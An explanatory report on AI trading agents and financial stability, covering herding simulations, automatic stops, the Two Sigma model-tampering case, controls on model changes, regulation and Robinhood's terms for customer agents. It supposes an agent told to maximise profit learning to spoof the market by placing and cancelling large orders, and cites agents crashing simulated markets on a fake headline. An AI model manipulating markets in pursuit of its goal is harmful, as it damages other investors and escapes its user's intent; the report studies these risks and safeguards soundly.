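In January, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach", Computer Weekly reports. The Bank rejected this in April and told the committee that it was testing for herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In one of the tests, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to compare language-model portfolio managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market. The project was still under way in June.

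### Do AI agents act alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how similar the remainders were across models. The remainders were correlated, so averaging across models cancels out only part of their variation. The variance was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging ten models would reduce it to about 0.011, and averaging a thousand only to about 0.010. More capable models were more alike, and using models from different companies made no significant difference.

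Similar behaviour helped when the models had good information. In a simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then showed every agent eight comments a round, all claiming that the official estimate of the stock's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This was a severe test, because no agent saw a comment that disagreed.

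Other experiments are more reassuring. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, repeated classic herding experiments and found that AI agents relied more than people on their private information and less on what others were doing. But instructions to maximise profit could make the agents herd. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that some frontier models settled on an asset's true value, but warned that markets mixing different models and people could become unstable in new ways.

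These findings are compatible, because an agent that ignores other traders and relies on its own reading of the news will still sell when they do if they all read the same false headline. Private information protects a market from herding only if it differs from one trader to the next.

### Stops that sell and stops that freeze

Shared risk rules may be more dangerous than shared models. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. Some agents reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and others halve them when a client's drawdown passes 15 percent. These automatic sales, along with a burst of trading after large price moves, drove the worst market-wide falls. Spreading clients among more AI providers changed the size of those falls by only 0.2 percent. Combining varied rule settings, sales spread over several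 days and a circuit breaker on the agents' trading made the falls 63 percent smaller.

The model's price rule shows why spreading sales out helps. If $q_t$ is the amount agents sell on day $t$, and a fraction $\psi$ of the backlog disappears each day as buyers arrive, then the backlog $F_t$ and the resulting price fall $d_t$ are

$$F_t = (1-\psi)F_{t-1} + q_t, \qquad d_t = Y\sigma_t\sqrt{F_t}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the stock's volatility and $Y$ is a constant. Suppose half the backlog disappears each day and volatility doesn't change. Selling everything at once creates a backlog of 1. Selling a fifth on each of five days creates a backlog that peaks at about 0.39, so the largest price fall is about 38 percent smaller. For a single fund, though, selling slowly means holding a falling investment for longer.

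Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that automatic controls can also prevent a crash. In a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. A fake headline also caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. An automatic freeze on orders that did not wait for the language model, combined with hard loss limits outside the model, removed both effects.

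The trading pause that American exchanges apply to individual stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Under the real rule, trading normally pauses only after a stock has stayed at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds. That may be too slow for a crash caused by agents that all sell at once.

Kohli's rules triggered sales after losses, whereas Wang and Saxena's freeze kept agents from adding to the selling. A drawdown breaker that only blocks new purchases falls between the two, because it adds no sales but removes a possible buyer. Both studies are simulations, and their results depend on how the researchers modelled the other traders.

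### Automatic stops and human stops

An automatic stop is faster than a person but can mistake an unusual day for a fault. Suppose a real failure happens $\lambda$ times a year and costs $r$ a minute, and the automatic stop acts $T$ minutes sooner than a person would. If it also causes $n$ false halts a year at a cost of $C$ each, it is worth having when

$$\lambda r T > nC$$

For example, a fund might lose $50,000 a minute in a failure that happens once in 20 years. Stopping the system 15 minutes sooner would save an average of $37,500 a year, so the fund could accept seven false halts a year if each cost $5,000. At Knight's rate of loss, the same 15 minutes would save about $7.7 million a year.

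A program that checks once a second makes nearly 6 million checks in a year of trading days, so to stay within seven false halts it can be wrong only about once in 800,000 checks. This favours simple limits, such as one on the total position, over software that tries to recognise strange behaviour. The formula leaves out the cost to everyone else when many firms' stops trip together, and a firm choosing its own threshold has little reason to count that cost.

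After its router stopped, Knight still held about $6.65 billion of unwanted long and short positions. In 37 stocks, its trades had made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent, so Knight had probably pushed prices up as it bought and down as it sold short. If prices had then reversed by 1 percent across all its positions, it would have lost another $66 million. Closing everything at once could have moved prices against Knight again, while waiting left it exposed to the market.

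A person is more useful at this point, because the choice depends on the firm's cash, its lenders and how many buyers there are. People are also better placed to decide when to restart. The firm can make that decision easier by agreeing beforehand what they must find out first, such as what caused the fault and whether the firm's record of its positions matches the broker's.

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of those enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

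## Who may change the system, and who answers for its trades?

A stop-loss or position limit outside the trading model offers little protection if the people who build the model can quietly change the limit. They may also be able to change the model. According to a January 2025 SEC order, an employee of the investment firm Two Sigma altered 14 live trading models without permission, and the firm traded client money on the altered versions until August 2023.

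### Two Sigma

A trading model consists of code, which sets out the method, and parameters, which are the numbers the method uses. Suppose a model forecasts an oil company's share price from two signals:

$$f = a x + b y$$

Here $x$ is a forecast based on profits, $y$ is one based on recent price movements, and the parameters $a$ and $b$ are their weights. If $x$ is a rise of 4 percent, $y$ is a fall of 2 percent and both weights are 0.5, the model expects a rise of 1 percent and buys. If somebody changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the model expects a fall of 0.8 percent and sells. The code is the same in both cases, so a colleague who compared only the code would miss the change.

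Two Sigma kept parameters for live models in a database called celFS, which many employees could edit freely. Staff had recognised the danger by March 2019, 32 months before the first known unapproved changes to the parameters in November 2021. The firm did not deal with it until August 2023.

The changes caused some funds and accounts to earn about $165 million less than they otherwise would have, and others to earn over $400 million more. Clients as a group gained at least $235 million, but a client whose fund did worse got nothing from the other funds' gains. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed to a $90 million civil penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC also objected to agreements that required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. Such terms may discourage people who know about a weakness from reporting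 it.

In September 2025 the SEC sued the modeller, Jian Wu (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). Prosecutors charged Wu the same day with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025) that Wu changed models after the firm had approved and released them, that he tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that his pay for one year came to about $23 million as a result. When the firm discovered the changes, Wu allegedly made more to hide the earlier ones.

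These allegations do not appear to have been tested at trial, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Wu blames Two Sigma's weak controls and says that unapproved changes were common practice there, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). The SEC's findings against the firm are consistent with the claim about weak controls, but weak controls don't give anyone permission to change the system.

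Human approval of each trade would probably not have helped, because the altered model produced both the forecasts and the orders, and a reviewer who compared them would have found that they matched. The right to edit a few numbers in a model can therefore matter more than the right to veto any order. If a model places 1,000 orders each trading day, a change that lasts 21 months affects about 440,000 of them.

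### Proposing, approving and installing a change

Two Sigma had a process for approving models before release, but no way to make sure that the approved version was the one used for trading.

A change to the system involves three decision rights: to propose it, to approve it and to install it in the live system. Someone who can both propose and install a change can skip approval. An approver who can also install it may install something other than what they reviewed, by mistake or on purpose. The safest arrangement gives each right to a different person, or leaves installation to a program that accepts only approved versions.

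Such a program can use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one digit of a parameter changes the hash. The approver signs a hash that covers the code and parameters together. Before trading each day, the live system recalculates the hash and does not start trading if it differs from the signed one. The program should also reject any change that widens the proposer's own authority, as the checks in *AllPath* do.

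The approver also needs reliable evidence. If Wu did choose misleading test data, a careful colleague could have read the results and approved the model in good faith. Someone other than the proposer should therefore choose the data and run the test, especially when the proposer's bonus depends on how well the model performs.

Separating these rights makes deliberate abuse much harder. If one employee in 200 would abuse the right to change a model, the chance that two employees chosen at random both would is one in 40,000. The real risk is higher if the approver is the proposer's friend or subordinate. Separation has some value even when the approver is careless, because the proposer has to submit the change, which leaves a record. But the Claude Code testers rejected fewer than 14 percent of dangerous commands, which is a good reason not to rely on the approver alone.

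A firm can also watch for changes in behaviour. It runs a copy of the approved model on a separate computer, feeds it the same data as the live model, and compares the portfolios that the two would hold:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i - w_i'|$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_i'$ are the shares of the fund that the live model and the copy would put in stock $i$. If the copy would put 50, 30 and 20 percent of the fund in three stocks, and the live model would put 45, 25 and 30 percent, then $\Delta$ is 10 percent. If nobody has changed the live model, $\Delta$ should stay close to zero. The comparison also detects accidents, such as the missed server update at Knight Capital.

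A model that retrains itself every night is harder to control, because its parameters are supposed to change. The firm could approve the training procedure and let each new version start automatically if its portfolio differs from the previous version's by less than 5 percent. The program should also compare each version with the last one a person approved, because 20 nightly changes of 4 percent in the same direction would replace 80 percent of the portfolio without reaching the 5 percent limit.

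These steps take time, which is a problem when a live model is losing money. A sensible exception is to let one person switch a model off but require two to switch it back on. A small firm may not have three suitable people, and a private investor is only one person, so both depend more on software to enforce the separation.

### What the law requires of brokers and trading firms

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker's surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

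The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund therefore can't substitute its own risk software for the broker's or raise the broker's limits itself, because a fund that wants to make a trade has an incentive to loosen whatever is blocking it. A narrow exception lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the end client better.

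The rule would have done little about Two Sigma's problem, because an altered model can send orders of ordinary size at ordinary prices. European rules also cover the model. RTS 6, a set of EU technical standards that has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and to keep the test environment separate from live trading. A person designated by senior management must authorise the release. A new algorithm starts under preset limits, such as caps on the number of instruments or the value of orders.

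Once the algorithm is trading, RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in that time. The firm also needs a kill function that can cancel any or all of its open orders, and it must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. A firm that buys its software from another company is still fully responsible for complying.

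A firm could still misuse the word "substantial" by treating new parameters as routine maintenance and never sending them for review, even though changing two weights in the oil example turned a purchase into a sale. ESMA's 2026 briefing guides supervisors on applying the existing rules but does not amend RTS 6. A test based on how much the portfolio changes, such as $\Delta$, would be harder to evade than one based on how many lines of code change.

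Britain kept these standards when it left the EU. It also makes firms certify that certain employees are fit for their jobs, including whoever approves the release of a trading algorithm or a material change to it. In the United States, employees of FINRA's member firms must register as securities traders, which involves an exam, if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy. An engineer at an AI company whose model devises strategies for thousands of brokerage customers generally doesn't have to register.

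### What regulators have said about trading agents

FINRA's oversight report for 2026 classifies AI agents as a new risk area, The Decoder reports, partly because they could act without human approval. FINRA suggests that firms consider where a person should stay involved, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict what it can do. It was still gathering information when it published these suggestions. In January, it asked firms how they were approaching the technology, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

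FINRA's general position is that existing duties still apply. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", as IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports. He also said firms need people accountable for the results and the models. This position is clear enough when a broker uses an agent for its own work, but less helpful when a customer connects an agent that another company built and the broker calls it the customer's tool.

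Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about that case on June 23. Their letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), contained 13 questions. Among other things, they asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required limits on position or order size. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) describes the letter as a request for information, not an accusation of wrongdoing.

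The letter also urged the SEC to revive a 2023 proposal that would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in the technology they use to guide investors. The SEC had withdrawn that proposal in June 2025, so it seemed unlikely to welcome the suggestion.

The lawmakers wanted answers by July 31. Two weeks after that deadline, no public reply had appeared, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), and none seems to have followed. In October the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" on AI (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*). The director was talking about advisers' own use of AI, so the remark doesn't settle what a broker owes a customer who uses their own AI agent.

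In February 2025 India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules for private investors who trade by algorithm through a broker's software connection. The rules treat the broker as the principal and the algorithm's supplier as its agent, and make the broker solely responsible for handling customers' complaints. If users can't see an algorithm's logic, its supplier must register as a research analyst. Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if the algorithms trade above a set speed. SEBI wrote these rules with conventional algorithms in mind, and it isn't clear how they apply to a customer who gives a general-purpose language model a few sentences of instructions.

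Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued guidance specifically on language models in November 2024. It treats their use for investment recommendations as high-risk and expects a person at the firm to check the output before it reaches the client. A year later, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover AI agents and hold a firm's board and senior management responsible for AI risk. Both sets of guidance cover firms' use of AI, so they leave much the same gap as in the United States when customers use their own AI tools.

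### What Robinhood's customers agree to

Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the losses. Robinhood says on its help page that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places orders, and that customers assume all risk for the agent's trades, including those it makes without asking. It also tells customers to monitor their positions. On its product page, the company says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents.

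Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or strategy. If the AI agent's choices count as the customer's own decisions, the broker has made no recommendation and that duty doesn't arise.

This argument is weaker for the ready-made agents that Robinhood introduced in September, because the company supplies their tools and connects them to its trading systems. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a version for employees who tested such an agent before its release, nevertheless says that the output comes from another company's language model and isn't Robinhood's recommendation. The terms for customers may differ, but the employee version covers several situations that the public help page doesn't:

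- The user is responsible for every trade the agent places while the approval setting is off, and also for trades it places while the setting is unavailable or malfunctioning.
- Scheduled tasks can run as often as once a minute, and the user has to monitor them.
- The user takes responsibility for manipulative trading by the agent, whether or not the user intended it.

A contract like this mainly settles whether the broker or the user pays. It doesn't bind regulators, and LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that Robinhood's terms leave the regulatory questions open. American securities law also voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Securities Exchange Act or the rules under it. A broker that has to run checks under the market access rule must therefore run them on an agent's orders too, whatever the customer has signed. But those checks protect the market and the broker's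 capital more than the customer, so a $1,000 purchase of a terrible stock will pass all of them.

Responsibility for market manipulation is harder to assign. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, points out that securities law often assumes an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. Suppose a customer tells an agent to make as much money as possible, and the agent learns that placing large orders and cancelling them moves the price in its favour. A person who did this deliberately would be spoofing, which is illegal. But the customer may never have heard of spoofing, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of intent. The customer can promise Robinhood to take responsibility, but that doesn't prove the intent a prosecutor would need to show.

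### Should customers who switch approval off bear the losses?

There is a good case that customers should bear the losses from an agent's trades. They decide how much to deposit, what to tell the agent and whether it must ask before trading. People who pick their own stocks already bear their losses, and letting software pick them is also the customer's decision. Many customers also seem to know that they are taking a chance. The Information reported in July that Robinhood customers were largely using agent accounts to experiment, while keeping their main accounts.

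Refunds would also encourage reckless trading. Suppose a customer's agent makes a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing $1,000, so that it earns nothing on average. If the broker refunds the loss, the same bet earns the customer $500 on average, and bigger bets earn more. A broker facing such claims would probably stop accepting outside agents, since it can't see all the instructions that customers give them.

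One argument against making customers pay for faults in a broker's software is that it gives the broker less reason to fix them. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If a software fault makes agents repeat their orders, one engineer might fix it in a week, while 150,000 customers each looking for duplicates for ten minutes a month would spend 25,000 hours a month in total.

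Customers also can't control many of the changes that affect an agent. The AI company may replace the underlying model, and the broker may alter the tools. According to Robinhood's employee agreement, the agent's memory of earlier conversations also influences its later actions, and add-ons from other companies can change its behaviour. An agent whose trading a customer approved of in June may therefore trade rather differently in September. At an investment firm, somebody would have to authorise changes like these, but the customer may not even hear about them.

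The way people use and sell these products makes close supervision unlikely. A 19-year-old trader with an account at Public told the Wall Street Journal (republished in the Hindustan Times) that it was "nice to make money without having to lift a finger". A customer with that attitude is unlikely to check positions every hour, and a broker that advertises overnight trading can hardly expect customers to do so.

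It's also doubtful that so much should depend on the approval setting. If customers read approval requests as poorly as the Claude Code testers did, leaving approval on would catch few bad trades. The setting would then affect blame more than risk. Some customers may not have had the choice, since Finder says Robinhood is still rolling out the setting for outside agents.

Robinhood's help page puts the risk of an AI agent's trades on the customer. It doesn't distinguish the agent's mistakes from the customer's, or specify who pays for faults in the broker's own systems. A fairer rule would depend on what caused the loss.

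| Cause of the loss | Who could have prevented it most easily |
|---|---|
| A stock falls after a purchase that followed the customer's instructions | The customer |
| The customer's instructions were careless | The customer |
| The broker's system sends an order twice | The broker |
| The approval setting is on but doesn't work | The broker |
| An update to the language model changes how the agent trades | The AI company |
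| The agent buys $10,000 of a stock after an instruction to buy $100 | The AI company, or the broker through a limit on order size |

A customer who switches approval off accepts that the agent will trade within its instructions without asking, and should bear the losses on those trades. That doesn't necessarily mean the customer has accepted a purchase a hundred times larger than the one they asked for, even though Robinhood warns that agents misinterpret instructions. The strongest argument for holding the customer responsible is that they accepted this risk by going ahead after the warning. But the warning doesn't help them spot the mistake in time, while a hard block at $200 per order would stop it.

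Many instructions are too vague to apply this rule easily. If a customer asks for "a few promising AI stocks" and the agent puts everything into one small company, the two sides can reasonably disagree about whether it followed the instruction. They would need a record of the request and the agent's actions. According to Robinhood's employee agreement, the company logs prompts, output and actions for its own agent, so it should be able to reconstruct what happened. With an outside agent, much of the conversation is on the AI company's systems, so a customer who might want to dispute a trade should keep a copy of the instructions.
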